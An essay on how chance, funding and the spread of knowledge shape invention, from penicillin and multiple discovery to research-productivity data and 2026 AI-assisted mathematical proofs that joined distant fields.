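Fleming's discovery of penicillin had very little effect for ten years. The substance was unstable, and neither Fleming nor the chemists who tried after him could purify enough of it to treat serious infections. He used the crude liquid mainly in the laboratory, to clear unwanted bacteria out of his cultures.

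At Oxford in the late 1930s, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began a systematic study of the antibacterial substances that microbes make, and Chain came across Fleming's paper. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract penicillin without destroying it. In May 1940 the team gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

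The first seriously ill patient the Oxford team treated with penicillin, a policeman called Albert Alexander, improved for several days in February 1941. The team had been recovering the drug from his urine, but it still ran out, and he died. By then they knew that penicillin worked and roughly how to make it, but they lacked the means to make enough.

Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States that summer. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. With government encouragement and wartime demand, Merck, Pfizer and other companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes. American penicillin production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945.

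Chance helped again at this stage. Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, noticed a yellow mould on a rotten cantaloupe in a fruit market. Yaqub describes it as 3,000 times more potent than Fleming's strain, a figure that may include improvements the laboratories made later. He counts the find as a serendipitous discovery in its own right. The Peoria laboratory was lucky to find such a good mould nearby, but it was already paying people to look and was testing moulds from many places, including soil that military crews had brought back from abroad.

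Chance supplied the original observation and, with help, a better mould. Funding paid for purifying penicillin, showing that it cured infections, and producing it in useful quantities. Allen's view that development is the hard part fits most of this history, since the observation was published in 1929 but saved almost nobody until somebody paid to develop it. Mokyr can reply that the Oxford team had something to develop only because a culture dish had been accidentally contaminated.

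Fleming's accident probably gave the world penicillin years earlier than it would otherwise have had it, though it is hard to know how many. Somebody would probably have found useful antibiotics anyway. In 1939 René Dubos, while looking for soil microbes that kill other bacteria, found gramicidin, which was too toxic to use inside the body. Selman Waksman's laboratory found streptomycin in 1943 through a deliberate search of soil microbes.

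### Discoveries with several discoverers

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Well-known cases include calculus, developed by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, proposed by Darwin and Wallace. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Such cases are hard to attribute to luck, because two people would have to be lucky in the same way at nearly the same time.

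Merton extended the argument in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many findings unpublished when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them without knowing about his work.

Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He still leaves room for genius, since he thinks a great scientist makes alone the discoveries that many lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. Merton also noticed that people had been rediscovering the theory of multiple discovery for centuries.

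Merton's condition about "enough investigators" is easy to overlook because historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned funders against cutting what they saw as wasteful duplication, because if they paid for only one team where there had been ten, the discovery might no longer be inevitable.

Duplication also protects discoveries from being lost. In 1897 Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, described experiments in which a *Penicillium* mould protected animals from dangerous bacteria. Hardly anyone paid attention. In Merton's terms, the signal was lost in the noise, and someone else had to make the discovery again.

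Lists of multiples show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to measure the rate. In structural biology, where scientists deposit protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved two teams working independently. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

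Suppose a researcher abandons an idea, and each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it. Clancy calculates that there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. Rediscovery is therefore far from inevitable, although the calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, and it may rise as related knowledge accumulates. The measured rates also exclude people who would have made a discovery but read about it first and moved on.

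Clancy found further evidence in periods when politics separated scientists. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely worked on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the country who might know the answer before he found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Separated groups evidently don't always make the same discoveries, at least within a few decades.

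Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. That would explain why the historical lists, which consist of famous cases, are so impressive. But people can race towards a big idea only if they anticipate it, and Mokyr defined macroinventions by their lack of clear precedent. He classed the telephone and the light bulb, two standard examples of multiples, as microinventions. His claim about luck could therefore be true despite a long list of multiples.

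### A thousand apples

Different people would sometimes make the same discovery independently even if discoveries were made at random. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 people who each pick one of 1,000 apples at random. Several people can pick the same apple.

The chance that one person misses a particular apple is 999/1000, so the chance that everyone misses it is

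(999/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.368

The chance that exactly one person picks it is 1,000 × (1/1000) × (999/1000)^999, which is also about 0.368. The remaining 0.264 is the chance that two or more people pick it. On average, 368 apples stay on the tree, 368 are each picked by one person and 264 are each picked by two or more.

These are almost exactly the proportions of a Poisson distribution, the pattern that the timing of the top English patents also seemed to follow. By coincidence, Merton and Barber had studied 264 multiples, so the two sets of numbers are easy to compare:

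| Number of people | Apples | Merton and Barber's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The match is close for discoveries made by up to four people, so a long list of multiples does not prove that discoveries are inevitable. The lottery that produces 264 multiples also leaves 368 apples unpicked. The match fails at the bottom of the table, where eleven discoveries had six or more discoverers. That would hardly ever happen if all apples were equally easy to reach, so some discoveries must have been riper than others, as Ogburn, Thomas and Merton thought.

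Price's orchard is also far more crowded than most of science seems to be. In his example, 42 per cent of the picked apples are chosen by more than one person. Lowering that to the 3 per cent that Clancy reports for some fields would take about 17 apples for every picker, with 94 per cent of them left on the tree. The comparison is rough, because researchers don't choose at random and often stop when they hear that somebody else has finished.

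### Buying more attempts

In the orchard, nobody can predict who will pick a particular apple, but the chance that someone will is 63 per cent with 1,000 pickers, 95 per cent with 3,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. A discovery can therefore be almost certain even though luck determines who makes it. The chances are the same whether the pickers are strangers or all work for one agent. If macroinventions depend on this kind of luck, a single agent can improve its chances by paying for more attempts.

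A single agent could also send each of its 1,000 pickers to a different apple, so that they collected all 1,000 instead of 632. But real attempts often fail. If half of them did, this arrangement would leave 500 apples behind, including half of the most valuable ones. If pickers failed independently, sending five to a valuable apple would raise the chance of getting it from 50 to 97 per cent, which is Merton's case for duplication. But five teams that all kept the lighting constant would all have missed the effect of daylight on bacteria.

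More attempts don't guarantee that the agent will have a discovery to itself. Suppose it employs 1,000 of the 10,000 pickers in an orchard of 1,000 apples, and each picker chooses an apple at random. The agent has a 63 per cent chance of choosing any given apple, but a rival will almost certainly choose the same one, and the agent has only about a 10 per cent chance of getting there first. Discoveries that everyone can see coming are roughly like this.

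In the sparser orchard, with 17 apples for each picker, rivals would also pick only about 5 per cent of the apples found by an agent that employed a tenth of the pickers. The agent would miss more than 99 per cent of the apples its rivals picked. It could keep most of its discoveries secret for a long time and still fall behind, unless it learned what everyone else had discovered.

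## What research spending buys, and in which field

Paying for more attempts makes sense only as long as each attempt keeps its value. Economists who think of ideas as something researchers produce, much as weavers produce cloth, express this in a simple equation:

growth of ideas = research productivity × research effort

In symbols, Ȧ/*A* = α*S*. *A* is the productivity of the economy, Ȧ/*A* is the percentage growth of *A* per year, *S* is the number of researchers, and α is research productivity, the growth that each researcher contributes. If α is constant, a country that permanently doubles its researchers also permanently doubles its growth rate. But if α halves while the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate stays the same.

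Allen's claim that eighteenth-century inventors needed money more than inspiration is hard to test, because hardly anyone recorded what they spent. Twentieth-century records are much better. Bloom, Jones and colleagues used them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) to measure research productivity (α), and found it falling everywhere they looked.

### Chips, crops and medicine

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Their clearest case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is growth of 35 per cent a year. By 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep that up, so each one contributed an eighteenth as much growth. The 2017 version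 of the paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues gives similar figures for other fields:

| What researchers were improving | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
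| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Survival from breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The chip figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of each company's research counts as chip research. The crop figures cover only seed research. When pesticide and herbicide research is included, the fall in research productivity for corn shrinks to 12-fold, and productivity for cotton rises.

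The evidence is weakest for medicine, because nobody records research spending by disease. Bloom and colleagues counted scientific papers instead, and if scientists now split the same work into more papers, measured effort has risen without any extra research. Drug companies do report their spending, and the number of new drugs approved for a given research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

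The last row of the table matters most for macroinventions because it covers the whole economy, including new lines of the period such as antibiotics and computers. It shows one of the steepest falls in research productivity. Mokyr expected each technique to level off until a macroinvention opened a new line. Research productivity could then fall in every existing line and still hold steady for the economy as a whole, as long as inventors kept starting new ones. Since it fell for the whole economy too, macroinventions, if they restart growth, have either come too rarely to make up for the decline elsewhere or become more expensive.

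### Is it really ideas that are getting harder to find?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 version, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. With 18 times as many researchers, each researcher in 2014 was therefore adding over 150,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. Research productivity rose enormously by this measure, though the same data show it falling sharply when measured by percentage growth.

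Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice between percentage and absolute gains matters less for the economy as a whole. Even if US productivity had quadrupled since the 1930s, the absolute gain per researcher would still have fallen about tenfold. Percentages also seem the right unit for an agent that hopes to outgrow its rivals, because its aim is to become larger relative to them.

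A second doubt is that researchers may often repeat one another's work. If so, 18 times as many of them produce less than 18 times as many ideas, even when ideas are no harder to find. Economists allow for this by replacing *S* with *S*^λ, where λ is below 1. With λ at 0.75, the 18-fold fall for chips becomes about 9-fold, and with λ at 0.5 it becomes about 4-fold. Nobody knows the right value. It would matter a lot to a single agent, which could avoid some of the waste by coordinating its researchers but would also lose the insurance that Merton saw in duplication.

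The most important revision, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), splits the equation in two. It examines the patents of all US firms over 45 years and measures separately how many patents firms got from their research and how much growth went with those patents. Patents per unit of research rose, and the link between a firm's patent growth and its growth in output per worker stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for declined.

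Jones may still be right that the typical patent contributes less than it used to, because Fort and colleagues related percentage growth in patents to percentage growth in productivity, and a 10 per cent rise in patents now takes many more of them than it once did. But their result weakens the usual reading of the 41-fold fall, that laboratories are running out of things to find. Some of the problem seems to arise after invention, perhaps in how ideas spread among firms, or to come from something unrelated to research, so an agent that made research much cheaper would not automatically fix it.

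Falling research productivity doesn't imply falling growth either. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on a progress studies forum, argues that growth depends on whether people get better at finding ideas, and put more effort into the search, fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Over the long run growth has accelerated, so they usually have. They could do so again if AI supplied the effort, but Bloom's figures suggest that, at the average US rate of decline of about 5 per cent a year, an agent would have to double its research effort roughly every 14 years just to keep growth steady.

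### Two attempts to trace inventions back to their sources

None of these figures separates macroinventions from small improvements, such as a slightly better seed. In the 1960s two American agencies studied what kind of research leads to useful technology and reached opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research had been worth the money. In Project Hindsight, its specialists compared 20 recent weapons systems with the equipment they had replaced. They traced each new feature to the pieces of research behind it, which they called events. Of about 700 events, 91 per cent were technology and 9 per cent were science, and almost all the science had a military purpose. Only two events, about 0.3 per cent, were research with no application in mind.

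*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) reported that the new systems owed their advantage to large numbers of innovations working together. Only 10 per cent of these innovations already existed when engineers designed the older system. This fits Hanson's picture of progress as many small pieces, but it also favours a large agent, because the Department of Defense had paid for most of the innovations.

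The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES (1968), short for Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science, followed five innovations back to their origins, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder. Of the critical events it identified, 70 per cent were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, 20 per cent were research with a practical mission, and 10 per cent were development.

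Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight went back only 20 years, while TRACES had no limit and found that 75 to 80 per cent of the non-mission research was already 15 to 20 years old when the innovation appeared. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission. Removing the oldest three-quarters of those leaves about 18. If the other 30 events were all recent, the non-mission share drops from 70 per cent to 37 per cent, so the shorter window would account for roughly half the gap between the two studies.

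Hindsight's comparison with older equipment hid the contribution of basic science in another way. If a 1950 radar and a 1965 radar both depend on nineteenth-century electromagnetism, comparing them shows only the difference in engineering. The specialists also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor, one of Hindsight's few science events, counted for no more than an improved manufacturing technique.

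The agencies' choice of cases probably explains some of the remaining difference between their findings. Weapons are made to order, and an electron microscope is more likely than a torpedo to have come out of physics. Each agency also found that its own kind of research mattered most. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis. The foundation's five hand-picked innovations are a poor sample, but Hindsight's 20-year limit would have hidden older science whatever the foundation's motives were.

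The two results are easier to reconcile than the agencies thought. Targeted spending produced most of the recent steps, which used science that was decades old and mostly published. A single agent could build on existing science in the same way for a long time, much as British engine builders used Italian and German physics without paying for it. It would need to produce new basic science itself only if it had used up the existing stock or other people had stopped adding to it.

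### What wartime money bought

Both studies started from successful technologies, so they could not show how much research had produced nothing useful. The Second World War allows the opposite approach, which starts with the spending and traces its results. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, under Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies for applied research on a scale the country had hardly seen before.

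The American wartime programme's best-known results were rapid developments of existing ideas. The discovery of penicillin had been published in 1929. Compact radar depended on the cavity magnetron, a source of powerful short radio waves that two physicists in Birmingham built in 1940 and that Britain then gave to the Americans. In both cases the programme funded the expensive development of a surprising advance made abroad.

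But the money also had effects that nobody had planned. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected data on every invention the office funded and traced what followed. Clusters of technology companies grew in the places across the country where the office had spent money, with more new high-tech firms and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Continuing orders from the office cannot explain this, because the war ended in 1945. Gross and Sampat think the clusters sustained themselves, as firms and skilled people attracted others.

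The office presumably chose places that were already good at research, which makes it harder to say how much of the later growth its spending caused. Still, a large buyer whose overriding aim was to win the war seems to have changed the direction of peacetime invention for a generation. The lasting growth went to the towns and companies that did the work, and through them to the rest of the economy.

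### Medical grants that pay off elsewhere

The third step of the argument against the single agent is that spending concentrated in one field doesn't join that field to others. The best test comes from the NIH, because each of its institutes has a budget for a particular group of diseases. If the money stayed in its field, the National Cancer Institute's grants should lead mainly to cancer patents.

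The NIH may spend more where discoveries are already likely, so comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would mislead. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the NIH's funding rules. Committees of scientists, each covering a topic such as cell signalling, rank the applications they receive. Each institute then pools the applications for its diseases from all the committees and funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Near the cut-off, whether an application is funded can depend on how strong the other applications to the same committee happened to be.

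Some research areas therefore get more money than others through luck. If six of the 50 applications closest to an institute's cut-off come from one area, one would expect the institute to fund three of them. If it funds four, the area has a windfall of one grant, worth about $1.6 million on average. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year between 1980 and 2005. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its windfall in the next, which is consistent with luck.

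They then traced the money to patents by looking for company patents that cited papers from the grants or papers on closely related subjects. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. A simpler comparison that did not rely on windfalls gave 3.6.

About half of the extra patents were for other diseases. The windfall method gives 1.4 patents in the disease area that the NIH had funded and 2.2 in other areas, while the simpler comparison gives 2.7 and 2.3. In both cases the two parts add up to more than the total, so only their rough proportion means much. As an explanation for the patents in other areas, Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the cancer institute might pay for a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and the results could also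 help people who work on regrowing tissue.

This is good evidence that research money can lead to results outside the area the funder chose. Aslan and colleagues' finding that narrowly targeted NIH grants produce at least as many surprises as other grants supports the same conclusion. Azoulay and colleagues' evidence is weaker for distant fields. Cancer and tissue repair are different subjects, but the same cell biologists might study both. The study also included only patents on chemicals, drugs and medical technology that cited at least one biomedical paper, so its data could not show a grant that led to a better battery or a new kind of computer.

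In the same study, an extra $10 million produced about 0.08 more patents on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or the market. Such patents are rare, so doubling the funding of an average area would increase them by 58 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for company patents in general. If money bought only minor improvements, these more important patents should have increased by a smaller percentage. However, a successful drug need not be a macroinvention, and fewer than one grant in twenty had a link to an approved drug even after 20 years.

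Because of those delays, a short window can miss many patent citations. Only about a fifth of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 produced research that a patent cited within ten years.

### Patient money

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses biologists to fund and lets them change what they study, whereas standard NIH grants pay for a specified project and usually last three to five years. HHMI appoints most of its biologists for five years at first, usually renews the appointment at least once, and gives those it drops two years of funding to wind down.

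The economist Gustavo Manso had argued on theoretical grounds that people explore more if early failure is tolerated and long-term success is well rewarded. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this by comparing 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and were funded mainly by NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, funding and personal details, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. They also compared changes in each person's output, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

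HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected, 55 per cent more papers in the top 5 per cent by citations, and nearly twice as many in the top 1 per cent. They also had 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before their appointment. The difference took four or five years to appear. Their topics were newer and overlapped about 10 per cent less with their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited their papers. These results are what one would expect from people taking larger risks. Fleming had found a similar spread of successes and failures among patents with unfamiliar combinations.

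The flops are the most persuasive part. If HHMI had simply picked rising stars, it is hard to see why they would start publishing more papers that hardly anyone cited. (They did publish more papers of every kind, which would account for some of the increase.)

The blog Nintil nonetheless considers the effect suspiciously large. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many top 1 per cent papers as the comparison group. Over whole careers the ratio was 2.65, a much smaller change than a doubling, though career totals include the earlier papers and so dilute any effect. The most successful of the 393 prize winners published 38 top 1 per cent papers in a career, against 144 for the most successful HHMI scientist, a gap so large that reweighting may not make the two groups comparable. Nintil also points out that fewer than 10 per cent of standard NIH grants run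 for three years or less, so the contrast in grant length is smaller than the paper suggests. It also doubts that a method designed for a small elite would work for everyone.

A further difficulty, which Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, is that HHMI scientists had more money as well as more freedom, and did not publish more papers per dollar. No funder has yet run an experiment on this scale to separate the two effects by giving similar scientists the same sum, some on strict terms and others on tolerant ones.

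Theorists also disagree about whether patience is best. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which funders get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly stopping the unpromising ones. Nintil objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given, when scientists who expect a funder to lose patience may never propose the slow, risky ones. An AI system that did its own research might not have this problem, since it would have no career to protect, but it would still have to judge which slow projects deserved more time.

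### Amount, concentration and direction

Arguments about whether money can buy inventions may be about how much a funder spends, how narrowly, or who decides what the researchers do. The evidence is stronger on some of these questions than on others.

More money generally buys more results, including some important ones, at a falling rate per dollar. The rate falls much faster in some fields than in others. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 per cent a year while chips improved by 35 per cent a year, so each 1 per cent of improvement reduced research productivity by about 0.2 per cent. For the four crops, research productivity fell by about 6 per cent a year while yields rose by about 1.5 per cent, so each 1 per cent of improvement reduced it by about 4 per cent. Weitzman's model, in which money eventually limits growth, assumes that the price of an idea stays the same. An agent that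 could choose would do far better to invest in a field where research productivity falls slowly as the technology improves, as it does in chips, than in one like corn.

Chips are also the best evidence that concentration can work. Companies raised their research effort 18-fold to improve one product, and it kept improving at the same rate for over 40 years. But chip makers, like Arkwright, concentrate on a product rather than a field, and they also buy optics, chemistry and materials science. The medical grants show that even money for one disease produces knowledge that others can use. Nobody seems to have tested whether a fixed sum produces more macroinventions when a funder spreads it over ten fields than when it all goes to one. The third step of the argument is a claim about this comparison, so it remains unproven, although the available evidence leans against it.

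The direction of research spending may matter most for the rarest discoveries, where its effect is also hardest to study. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought it was almost certain to fail. The NIH still funded the application, and Capecchi put nearly all of the money into the third project. It worked within four years. When he applied for a renewal, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize.

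Obeying would have changed neither the amount of money nor the field. He succeeded because the NIH had little control over his work between applications. A single agent that supervised its researchers more closely would have missed the discovery, though it would have saved the money.

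## Can AI systems make connections between fields?

People can invest in connecting two fields only after somebody has noticed a possible connection. Arkwright hired clockmakers because he knew roughly what they could do. Scientists today are less likely to know what a colleague in a distant field could do for them, because each of them learns a smaller share of all knowledge. An AI system trained on the writings of every field might notice more of these possible connections. If it does, the fourth step of the argument against a single agent becomes doubtful, because that step assumes that an agent which reinvests in itself stays inside its own field.

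### The burden of knowledge

Each generation has to learn physics and medicine from scratch, however much the previous one discovered. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who modelled recipes) analyses how this affects inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2008). He represents the knowledge behind a technology, such as aircraft or drugs, as a circle. An inventor chooses how much of the circle to cover, the breadth *b*, and has to learn that part to its current depth, *D*, so the amount to learn is *b* × *D*. If *D* doubles and people study for as long as before, each of them can cover only half as much of the circle. They could study for longer, but they would have fewer years left for inventing.

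American patents from 1975 to 1999 show both responses. The average age at which inventors got their first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Lone inventors became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to change fields between patents. The ages are the weakest part of this evidence, since Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. Cheaper travel and telephone calls could also have made teams larger, but they don't explain why lone inventors changed fields less often.

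Jones also compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where knowledge was deeper, teams were larger and lone inventors changed fields less often. But inventors got their first patent at about age 29 in almost every field, from furniture to organic chemistry. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that demanded many more years of training for the same income, so people in deep fields learn a smaller part of their field instead.

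A team can make up for narrow training if its members know which expert they need. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the architecture of the first microprocessor without knowing how to turn it into a working chip. They found Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world who did know, according to an account that Jones quotes. But people don't look for an expert in a subject they have never heard of, so specialists are most likely to miss connections to those subjects.

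The burden of knowledge may also explain part of the fall in research productivity. Researchers could be contributing less because they take longer to reach the frontier, even if there is as much to find there as ever. AI would help a great deal with that problem, because a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it can afford without training each one separately. But if good ideas are running out, learning faster will only use them up sooner.

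### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, showed that a missed connection could be found by reading. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". They arise when two groups of researchers each publish half of an argument and nobody reads both halves.

His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries in the fingers close, so that the fingers turn white and numb. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes the reasoning:

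1. Articles on Raynaud's syndrome (C) included a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. These blood factors are B.
2. Swanson searched for articles on the same blood factors that did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these articles reported that fish oil in the diet (A) makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. No article connected A with C, so it was a new hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

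Swanson found a link between magnesium and migraine in a similar way. He and Neil Smalheiser then partly automated the method in a program called ARROWSMITH, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes. The program compares the titles of articles on A with those of articles on C, discards several thousand common words, and lists the terms that appear in both. An expert reads the list and decides which terms suggest a real mechanism.

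That last decision is difficult because nearly everything in medicine is connected to nearly everything else through some third thing, such as inflammation or blood pressure. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly connected with Raynaud's and ranked the list by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more elaborate statistical measure put it 1,512th. Magnesium did better on the list for migraine, at 166th and 458th respectively. The same paper points out that Swanson already had a particular pair in mind, rather than starting from one disease and looking for anything connected to it. His famous cases are therefore stronger evidence that the literature can support an existing hunch than that it can supply a new one.

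Fish oil also had to work in patients. A double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), gave 32 patients twelve capsules of fish oil or olive oil a day, then chilled their hands in water and timed how long blood kept flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease benefited. Among them, five of the eleven who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The published analysis puts this difference on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), but a direct count of the possibilities gives weaker evidence. If six of those twenty patients were going to stop having attacks whichever oil they took, at least five of the six would have landed in the fish-oil group about one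 time in eight.

Twenty years later, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled the randomised trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of fatty acids. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, though most of the trials were old and of poor quality. Developers of newer programs usually test them by checking whether they rediscover Swanson's connections, and Bekhuis wrote that clinical researchers had validated much of his work. For fish oil, "validated" overstates the evidence. The connection was new, sensible and worth testing, but after more than twenty years doctors still couldn't say whether it was right.

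### What the results of 2026 joined

Large language models can follow an argument, whereas ARROWSMITH could only match words. They were also trained on far more text than any specialist has read. By May 2026 mathematicians were noticing surprising connections between subfields in the models' proofs, for instance in a solution to one of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, quoted in a *Nature* feature (Castelvecchi, 2026), recalls that a year earlier people thought such models might never get beyond their training data.

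In August OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems. One of them concerned quantum parallel repetition, which asks how fast the chance of winning a game falls when players who share quantum particles have to win many rounds at once. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on the problem as a graduate student, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the proof started from a paper of his own and then used tricks that operator theorists, who work in a neighbouring branch of mathematics, probably knew already. This is very close to what Benjamin Jones's theory would predict, because the tricks needed for the proof existed but the people who knew them were not working on the problem.

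A much larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The problems came from most of the broad areas of mathematics, a wider range than any living mathematician works in.

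The best evidence of an AI system connecting distant fields comes from Roman Sauer, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper on the curvature of spaces at large scales, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in a second paper. The trick and both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's view, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. People had first connected ergodic theory to geometry, but the model found new uses for the connection. It is unlikely that anyone suggested the trick, because most of the problems went to the model with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New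 Math from OpenAI* (2026).

The most celebrated of the October results joined methods that were more closely related. The Riemann hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, all have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. Leech and colleagues note that the paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also getting the full hypothesis, so combining closely related methods can evidently be as surprising as combining distant ones.

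On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof adapts one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times over at the points he wanted to count. Tracking how many times it vanishes requires something like differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude got the same effect with long chains of theta lifts. These are operations from the theory of automorphic forms, a part of number theory that studies highly symmetric functions.

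The proof joined ideas that few people would have put together, but Alpöge chose which ideas to join. Since his student days he had prepared for the problem by learning every tool that might matter, as if trying to overcome the burden of knowledge alone. He picked two very different ideas that worked together in a toy example and found the right setting in which to combine them. Claude then got further than he had, working out, among other things, how long the chains had to be. The result relies heavily on earlier work by other people. Rubinstein's unfinished 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), includes a census of the published theorems that the proof uses.

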